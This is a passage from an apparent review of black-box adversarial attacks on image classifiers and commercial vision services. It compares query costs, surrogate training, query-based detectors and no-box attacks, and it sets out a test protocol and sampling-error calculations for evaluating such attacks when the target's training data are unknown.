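| Feng and colleagues (2020) | Imagga | 20 | Removal of the three top labels | 75.7 on average, median 21 |

The first two attacks come closest to a fair comparison. They used the same photograph, the same budget and labels that are close in meaning. But Google changed its model between the two attacks, and by March 2019 the original altered picture no longer worked. The service kept changing during the second study. About 400 queries were enough at a budget of 0.05 in January 2019, but the attack took about 500 at twice that budget in May.

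The figure of 2.9 is for an untargeted attack, which is far easier, and it counts any change in the top label as a success, which is a weak criterion. Some of the 91% probably succeeded on the first query, before any search, which would make them ordinary transfer attacks with 20 surrogates. However, Cai and colleagues had a smaller perturbation budget, 12/255 instead of about 26/255. The best comparison for their method is the earlier TREMBA, which needed roughly three times as many queries, 8 per image, in a similar test with the same success criterion.

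The test on Imagga, a commercial tagging service that recognises more than 3,000 kinds of everyday object, had a stricter goal. In *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose 20 ImageNet pictures and tried to remove all three of the original top labels from each answer within 500 queries. Their attack first uses surrogate models to train a network that turns random noise into perturbations likely to work for a given picture. For a new target, it keeps most of that network and uses the target's answers to adjust only the average and spread of the noise.

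The attack succeeded on 17 of the 20 pictures (85%), compared with 14 (70%) for the best of ten rival methods. A 95% confidence interval for the 85% runs from about 62% to 97%, so the test can't establish which method is better. The average of 75.7 queries excludes the three failures. If each failure used all 500 queries, the attacker would have made about 164 queries per success.

Feng and colleagues present Imagga as a target whose training data did not overlap with the surrogates' data. But they also describe its training set as unknown, so they can't rule out an overlap. Imagga may have trained on ImageNet.

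### The cost of missing data in queries

Feng and colleagues give better evidence about overlap in a laboratory experiment with CIFAR-10. They first trained surrogates and targets on the same pictures, then on different pictures from the same categories, and finally on pictures from different categories. The table shows the average number of queries per successful untargeted attack across four target architectures. SignHunter serves as a control because it uses only queries and no surrogates.

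| Attack | Same pictures | Different pictures, same categories | Different pictures and categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, surrogates and queries | 53 | 100 | 121 |
| SignHunter, queries only | 189 | 162 | 149 |

Without shared pictures, the surrogate-based attack needed about twice as many queries but succeeded at least 98% of the time. Judging by the control, the targets had also become slightly easier to attack, probably because each now had only half of the training pictures, so the doubling may understate the effect of the missing data. Even with no shared pictures or categories, surrogates still saved 19% of queries, down from 72%.

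An attacker who can send a few hundred queries per picture may thus do almost as well without the training data. But both halves of CIFAR-10 contain the same style of small photograph, and a surrogate trained on a different kind of picture might save fewer queries or none.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Instead of spending queries on each picture, an attacker can spend them once on training a surrogate. The attacker sends the service a set of pictures, stores the labels and trains a network to give the same ones. The difficulty is choosing pictures that reveal much about the target. In *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tried this with 4,000 photographs that had almost nothing to do with the target's categories, and found that the photographs alone made a poor training set. They had more success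 with a generator, a network that turns random noise into new pictures:

1. The generator makes a batch of pictures.
2. The target $V$ labels them.
3. The surrogate $S$ trains on those labels.
4. The generator adjusts itself to make more useful pictures, and the cycle starts again.

The surrogate's loss has one part for the target's label $y_V$ and another for its scores:

$$\ell_{CE}(S(x),\, y_V) + \alpha\,\|S(x) - V(x)\|^2$$

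If the target returns only labels, $\alpha$ is zero. Earlier generators were designed to make pictures that clearly belonged to different categories. Sun, Cheng and colleagues designed theirs to make pictures near the boundary between two categories, because a surrogate learns little about that boundary from pictures that are easy to classify. They also used the 4,000 unrelated photographs to keep the generated pictures reasonably close to real ones.

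The table gives untargeted success against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of scenes as the unrelated pictures.

| Pictures for training the surrogate | Target returns scores | Target returns labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated photographs (Knockoff) | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| Generated (DaST) | 26.2% | 17.3% |
| Generated (DDG) | 39.3% | 27.9% |
| Generated near the boundaries, with unrelated photographs as a guide | 64.1% | 61.2% |

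For the best method, hiding the scores lowered success by only three points. Hiding scores therefore makes training a surrogate only slightly harder, while it makes estimating a gradient much harder. Targeted success was much lower, at 32.6% with scores and 29.9% without.

The main drawback of these generators is the number of queries they need, because the target has to label new pictures throughout training. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that some recent methods need millions. With a limit of 5,000 queries, the best earlier method in the paper's comparison produced a CIFAR-10 surrogate that was 12.6% accurate, hardly better than the 10% expected from random guessing.

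Shi and colleagues avoided most of those queries by first training the surrogate on pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They made 200,000 pictures for each task, using prompts such as "a photo of a church". On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was 80.6% accurate before any queries. Labels from the target raised its accuracy to about 82% after 5,000 queries and 88% after 200,000, compared with about 93% for the target itself.

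The researchers allowed the attacks 150,000 queries and perturbations of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, when the target returned only labels, untargeted attacks succeeded 70.8% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method, and targeted attacks succeeded 70.7% of the time, compared with 29.8%. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of 98.7%, and a separate analysis reports untargeted success rising to 99.3% at 200,000 queries. Access to the target's scores might explain some of the difference, but the lower figures are the safer guide to a service that returns only labels.

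A more accurate surrogate was not always better for attacks. During training on the synthetic images, attack success peaked within the first five passes and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. An attacker who trained for the closest match to the target would therefore have trained too long.

Researchers call such methods "data-free" in the sense that the attacker collects no photographs, but Stable Diffusion was itself trained on a huge collection of pictures, and the images it generates reflect some of what it learned from them. The prompts also require the names of the target's categories, which Amazon publishes and Google does not. Shi and colleagues made 2,000 pictures per category for CIFAR-100, and at that rate a service with 3,000 labels would require six million. Neither they nor Sun, Cheng and colleagues report an attack on a commercial service.

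Jalwana and colleagues propose a variant for attackers who don't know the label list. They train the surrogate on pictures collected from the web, then query the target to bring the surrogate's internal representation closer to the target's. They also use a hardened network to blend features of a second category into a picture, and suggest that such mixed pictures could reduce the number of queries.

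### Price, speed and detection

Price does little to prevent most of these attacks. At Google's 2019 prices, Juuti and colleagues estimated that their attack cost about $0.60 per picture and the original attack on the skiers about $26, which works out to roughly $1.30 per thousand queries. At that rate, the 2.7 million queries for a target that returns only labels would cost about $3,500 for one picture. Training a surrogate with 150,000 queries would cost about $200, and the attacker could then use it for any number of pictures. An attack that needs 500 queries per picture would use the same number of queries after 300 pictures.

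Rate limits matter for attacks that need many queries. If a service accepted ten queries a second from each customer, 500 queries would take less than a minute, 50,000 would take about 80 minutes, and 2.7 million would take more than three days. Computing time can also slow an attack. Each query in the attack by Cai and colleagues took about 18 seconds to prepare with 20 surrogates on one graphics card.

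A service can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives. An attacker who estimates a gradient sends many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers seldom do. Blacklight, one of the best-known detectors, divides each incoming picture into segments, converts these into short codes and raises an alarm if too many match the codes of earlier queries. This can also flag customers who have good reasons to send similar pictures, such as frames from a surveillance camera, and attackers have found ways around detectors that rely on similarity alone.

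The system in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) picks out groups of similar pictures, then adds a second test that checks how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern, while scores for camera frames should vary independently. In their experiments, the system detected all the attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. Earlier detectors caught 97% and had a false-alarm rate of 42%.

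Even 6% could be too many for a large service. If one customer in 10,000 is an attacker and the service flags 6% of the rest, it would flag about 600 innocent customers for each attacker it catches. The actual number might be much lower, because most customers don't send groups of similar pictures and would pass the first test.

Detection of this kind is also designed to catch attacks that send long series of similar queries, so it has very little to find when an attack uses three queries per picture. An attacker who trains a surrogate on synthetic pictures sends thousands of different images, and if the attacker prepares them all in advance, no query depends on an earlier answer. Both tests would probably miss this attack, although the number of queries might still attract attention.

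Providers can also return less information. Lee and colleagues describe cutting off the scores or adding noise to them as an easy defence against score-based attacks. But honest customers lose the same information, and the results of Sun, Cheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could respond by training a surrogate on the labels.

### Models that outsiders cannot query

Outsiders can't query some models. Microsoft's celebrity recognition is open only to approved customers, and a company may run a classifier entirely inside its own systems. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) deals with an attacker who can't query the target and has at most 20 pictures from two categories, including the pictures to be altered.

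An ordinary classifier trained on 20 pictures memorises them and learns little that applies to other models. The attacker therefore trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then builds a new one from the compressed version. It is trained to turn every picture of the first category into one fixed example of that category, and every picture of the second into one fixed example of the second. To do this, the network has to learn what separates the two categories. The best version tested produced 20 such outputs at once, each with its own pair of examples. The attacker then alters a picture so that the output moves towards the example of the wrong category.

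The researchers tested the altered pictures on eight public ImageNet models, with a large budget of 0.1. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Training pictures | Average accuracy of the targets under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Autoencoder trained to undo rotations, without labels | 20 | 45.4% |
| Autoencoder with fixed examples | 20 | 31.3% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.3% |

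The best autoencoder outperformed a surrogate pretrained on the targets' own training data. Visible damage to the pictures can't be the whole reason, because the ordinary classifier had the same budget and achieved far less. But the comparison also favours the autoencoder because its attack ended with 100 steps of a technique that strengthens changes in a network's middle layers and helps them transfer, while the pretrained surrogate used only the basic many-step attack. With the same technique, the pretrained surrogate might have done better than the autoencoder.

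The researchers also tried the method on Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service, and compared it with a face-recognition model trained on millions of images. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the small surrogates reduced the service's accuracy to 15.4% and the large model reduced it to 14.3%. At 0.08, the figures were 33.7% and 21.9%, so the small sample's disadvantage grew from about 1 point to about 12. The missing data could matter considerably more at 8/255, which is less than half of 0.08.

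## How to evaluate attacks when the training data are unknown

Attackers in published experiments have had anything from 20 pictures to the target's whole training set, so a success rate means little until the reader knows what the experimenters gave the attacker. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, dating from 2014 to 2023, by what each one assumes. They asked four questions about every attack:

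- Can the attacker send pictures to the target before the final one?
- Does the target return only a label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them?
- Does the attacker's data overlap completely, partly or not at all with the target's, in the kinds of picture and in the labels?
- Does the attacker start with enough data to train a useful model ("sufficient") or not ("insufficient")?

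The answers give 24 combinations, and the researchers found no attack for half of them.

| Attacker's data | No queries | Queries, label only | Queries, top few scores | Queries, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, insufficient | Yes | Yes | One attack | Yes |
| No overlap, sufficient | None | None | None | None |
| Partial overlap, insufficient | Yes | None | None | One attack |
| Partial overlap, sufficient | None | None | None | None |
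| Complete overlap, insufficient | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Complete overlap, sufficient | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |

Because companies keep their training data secret, Suya and colleagues regard "no overlap" as the setting closest to real APIs. Later in the paper, they describe a slightly different setting as perhaps the most relevant in practice: the attacker has plenty of pictures that somewhat resemble the target's. An attacker can collect pictures from the web or open datasets but cannot draw from the company's private pool. This second setting is probably the better guide to a general image service, which has to recognise the same everyday objects that fill public collections. It is also the emptiest part of the table, with no attack for any of the eight combinations of sufficient data with partial or no overlap.

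The researchers suspect that these settings are difficult as well as neglected. They tested this on another little-studied setting, in which the target returns only the top few scores, as commercial services usually do. They adapted a strong random-search attack to use the top score, and it easily beat the one existing method. But an attack that ignored the scores and used only the label mostly did better still. Extra information should never hurt an attacker, so the methods for using partial scores must still be poor.

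### Attacks under the wrong heading

Some of the empty cells result from how Suya and colleagues classified the attacks. Mainly for convenience, they put attacks that use no data under "no overlap", although these attacks have no data to compare with the target's. Going by the references in their table, 48 of the attacks under that heading use only queries. These attacks would work the same way whatever data the target was trained on, so their results can't be used to measure how much having the wrong data weakens an attack.

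Under another rule, the researchers classify pretrained surrogates by the data the downloaded model learned from, and count the attacker's own data as zero. That suits an attacker who only downloads a model, but the researchers also apply the rule to attacks that used many pictures. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* describes generators trained on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 X-rays. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures to attack models for seven other tasks, and argued that an attacker who has ImageNet might as well use all of it. The survey lists both attacks as having insufficient data, although it defines "sufficient" as enough to train a classifier or a generative model that helps the attack. It also lists the attack by Richards and colleagues, who trained their surrogates from scratch, as having a pretrained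 surrogate and no data.

Moving these attacks would fill the empty cells for attackers who cannot send queries, but the combination of queries with plentiful, poorly matched data would remain nearly empty. The closest example is the CIFAR-10 experiment by Feng and colleagues with different pictures and categories, but Suya and colleagues list that attack under complete overlap. The experiments by Suya and colleagues do not test this combination either, because they used 100 ImageNet pictures, with ImageNet models as both surrogates and targets.

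### Shared training data in the papers of 2026

The usual transfer experiment still uses ImageNet for both the surrogate and target models. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses a ResNet-50 surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) also uses a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack ten ImageNet classifiers. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) uses two ImageNet surrogates and 12 targets, and *Season* (2026) calls a similar setup the "standard" black-box setting. *IDATA* (2026) mainly uses the same 1,000 pictures as the Wang benchmark and adds tests on birds and cars.

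*The Scissors Effect* (2026) pairs surrogates with targets within CIFAR-10 and within ImageNet. Its released code stops if the same model is used as both surrogate and target, but the different models still share training data. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) covers 3,500 combinations of medical-imaging models, attacks and budgets, and in all of them the surrogate and target also belong to the same dataset.

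Some papers do not assume that the surrogate and target share training data. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* includes attackers whose dataset differs from the target's, and Mamede and colleagues varied the training data systematically. Nie and colleagues attacked commercial multimodal models with CLIP surrogates, as did *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which reports results on 15 targets. In those two cases, the training data may still overlap by an unknown amount. The papers discussed here are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of the field uses common data, but they do show that using it remains an accepted default.

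### Realistic and well-informed attackers

The deepfake experiment by Mamede and colleagues measures most clearly how much shared training data helps an attack. Their 60 detectors combine six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of faked training images. They altered 2,000 faked faces against each detector, tested the altered faces on all the others, and compared pairs of detectors that differed in only one respect. They used two attacks. AutoAttack runs several standard attacks, and CW-EOT searches for a perturbation that survives small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared feature added to the success rate.

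| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Faked images used in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

CW-EOT transferred better than AutoAttack overall and also gained far more from shared training data. An experiment with matched data would therefore exaggerate both CW-EOT's success and its lead over AutoAttack. All the training sets drew on the same source of face videos, so the gain from shared data could be larger when the comparison is a surrogate trained on wholly unrelated data.

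Results like these support researchers who say that shared training data inflates estimates of real risk. Zhang and colleagues argue that most earlier work assumed access to the target's training data, even though a company is unlikely to leak information about a deployed model. Inkawhich and colleagues had earlier made a similar criticism.

Mamede and colleagues worry more about a false sense of safety. They conclude that hiding a detector's model and training data does not show that the detector is robust. Attacks built on a single surrogate fooled the average target on only 7% of pictures with AutoAttack and 20% with CW-EOT. The rate rose to 64% when the researchers used every surrogate that had a different architecture from the target and had not been trained on the target's full set of faked images, and counted a success if any altered version of a picture worked.

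That attacker had 30 to 40 surrogates and two attacks, which makes 60 to 80 versions of each picture. An attacker who can upload all of them could reach 64%, but one who can upload only one version cannot know which will work and should expect a rate much closer to the single-surrogate averages. With the matching surrogates included, the rate was 96%, so withholding the architecture and the complete data lowered the rate by about 32 points, though part of that difference may come from having fewer surrogates to choose from.

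Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, raise a related problem with secret defences. Even if a company hides its defence, the general method is often public and someone may have released a similar version. They tested purifiers, which clean a picture before it reaches the classifier. Attacks computed through one public purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time against others, at a budget of only 4/255. But they used the same classifier to compute and test the attacks, so the result applies to a company that hides its purifier but not its classifier.

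Cryptographers have a long-standing rule, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. Training data makes a bad key because a company whose training set leaked would have to collect new pictures and retrain, whereas replacing a leaked password takes minutes. Part of the set may never have been secret, if it came from public collections or the company started from a public pretrained model. Secrecy can still lower an attacker's success, as the 19 points for CW-EOT suggest, but a company can't count on keeping that advantage.

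Testing an attack with data that differ from the target's training data estimates how often an outsider would succeed today, which matters to a customer choosing a service. Testing it with the target's own training data estimates how well the model would resist attack if those data became known. A company needs the second test to claim that a defence works, because otherwise it can't tell whether the defence stopped the attack or the attacker merely lacked information.

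A company can run both tests on its own model and compare them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use a ratio that suits this purpose:

$$\frac{\text{success of the transfer attack}}{\text{success with full access to the target}}$$

If an attack with full access to the model succeeds 90% of the time and a transfer attack succeeds 30% of the time, the ratio of transfer to full-access success is 0.33, so most of the model's protection comes from what the attacker does not know. If the rates for a hardened model are 40% and 30%, the ratio is 0.75, and secrecy adds little to the protection from hardening.

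*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that organisations test with at least three surrogates, including one very similar to their own model and one very different. It measures similarity by comparing the networks' internal representations. Only the model's owner can make this comparison, because an API customer never sees the target's representations.

### A test protocol

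An experiment that is meant to show the effect of unknown data needs the following steps:

1. Record the source of every training set, including those for pretraining and for any attack generator, and mark what remains unknown.
2. Change image, distribution and label overlap one at a time.
3. Repeat the test with small and large amounts of attacker data.
4. Give competing attacks the same knowledge and the same running time.
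5. Test unaltered pictures and pictures with random noise alongside the altered ones.
6. Train the models more than once and report the spread.
7. Record the date of every API test, and the model version if the service returns one.

Alecci and colleagues offer a starting point for the second step. They cross three conditions, namely the source of the data, the architecture and the balance between categories, which gives eight cases from a perfect match to a complete mismatch. But a new source changes the individual pictures and their distribution together. Separating the two takes a split collection, and separating labels from pictures takes a second set of labels. Suppose the target learns from half of a collection of dog photographs, sorted by breed. Five surrogates with equally many pictures would be enough:

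| Surrogate's training data | Image overlap | Distribution overlap | Label overlap | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's half, by breed | Complete | Complete | Complete | Baseline |
| The other half, by breed | None | Complete | Complete | Effect of losing the individual pictures |
| Dog photographs from another source, by breed | None | Partial | Complete | Further effect of a different distribution |
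| The target's half, by coat colour | Complete | Complete | None | Effect of losing the labels |
| Dog photographs from another source, by coat colour | None | Partial | None | Combined effect |

All five surrogates should start from the same pretrained network, or all should be trained from scratch. Otherwise a difference in pretraining, which changed CW-EOT's result by 21 points, could hide the effect under study.

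The experimenter should test the amount of data separately because a surrogate trained on 500 pictures may fail from having too few pictures rather than too little overlap. Each row could be repeated with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 pictures. Suya and colleagues found few studies of this kind. They recommend comparing attacks designed for scarce data with those designed for plentiful data at both ends of the range.

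#### Equal knowledge and equal time

A new attack can look better than an old one simply because it uses more information. A query attack called ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogate models, had outperformed the Square attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same surrogates in the simplest way, by trying a transfer attack first and running Square only on the images on which that failed. This combination of older methods lowered the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, while ODS-RGF needed 1,242, about ten times as many.

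Comparing attacks over equal numbers of steps can be just as unfair, because a step may take much longer in one attack than in another. Over 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, but it was nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of five pictures. With enough steps, MIDI-FGSM's targeted success rose from under 20% to nearly 80%.

Suya and colleagues advise running each attack until its success on the target stops rising, but an attacker who can't query the target can't see when that happens. Nor can the attacker judge it from success on the surrogates, which reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. Against a hardened target, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell with further steps. A realistic test should set the stopping rule using practice models before anyone looks at the target's outputs.

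#### Controls for noise and existing errors

Adding random noise with the same budget and L2 norm as the attack shows how many errors come from damage to the picture alone. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest two further checks, untargeted attacks at 4/255 and targeted attacks at 16/255, the latter because general damage seldom produces one chosen label. They advise against relying on targeted attacks at 4/255, because nearly every method scores too close to zero to compare.

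Researchers disagree about whether to count pictures that the target misclassifies before any attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues keep only pictures that every system under comparison classifies correctly before the attack. *The Scissors Effect* argues that a claim about an attack's performance should cover all pictures. Filtering removes errors that the attack didn't cause, but it can leave an unusually easy set of pictures. If five systems were each right on 80% of pictures and their errors were unrelated, only about 33% of the pictures would remain. The simplest solution is to report accuracy on all pictures before and after the attack, along with the attack's success rate on pictures the target originally classified correctly.

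The experimenter should also save every picture as an ordinary image file before testing it, as Wang and colleagues, who compiled the benchmark, recommend.

#### Tests on a commercial service

An outsider can't change a service's training data, so a test on an API can vary only the surrogate's, which is why it matters to name the exact surrogate. Nie and colleagues list the full identifier of each CLIP version, which for one model includes the name of the LAION collection it was trained on, and the interface they used to reach each target. Testing several surrogates with different, documented training sets would show how much the result depends on the attacker's choice of surrogate, but not which training set resembles the company's.

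If a tester sends the unaltered images in March and the altered ones in May, a change of model in between could look like a successful attack. Sending unaltered, noisy and altered versions in random order during the same session avoids this. Sending the unaltered set again at the end would show whether the model's answers had changed during the session.

### Sampling error

Even a careful test gives an uncertain answer if it uses few pictures. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin of error is roughly

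$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, where the margin is widest, this gives:

| Pictures | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 60 | 12.7 |
| 200 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 |

A measured rate of 50% on 60 pictures is compatible with a true rate of about 37% to 63%. With 200 pictures, the number Mao and colleagues used for each combination of surrogate and attack, the range is 43% to 57%. Reducing the margin to two percentage points takes about 2,400 pictures.

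The formula assumes that the pictures are independent, but pictures from the same category often are not. Suppose 200 pictures include 20 from each of ten categories, and the results for two pictures in the same category have a correlation of 0.1. The variance grows by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, and the margin rises from 7 points to about 12. For a service with thousands of labels, testing one picture from each of 200 categories is better than testing 20 from each of ten.

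Comparing two attacks takes fewer pictures if both alter the same ones. If each attack ran on a separate set of 200 pictures and succeeded on about half, the difference between their success rates would have a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points. If they instead shared the same 200 pictures, and the first alone succeeded on 15 and the second alone on 5, the first would lead by 5 points with a margin of error of only about 4.3. The margin is smaller because the pictures on which both succeed or both fail no longer add noise to the comparison.

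More pictures can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the models. Mamede and colleagues had 3,540 pairs of detectors for each attack, all drawn from the same 60 detectors, so they calculated their margins by leaving out one detector at a time, both as surrogate and as target. For the 19-point effect of shared training images, this gave a 95% range of 14.6 to 23.5 points. They trained each detector only once, so the range does not include variation from retraining the same detectors with different random starting values.
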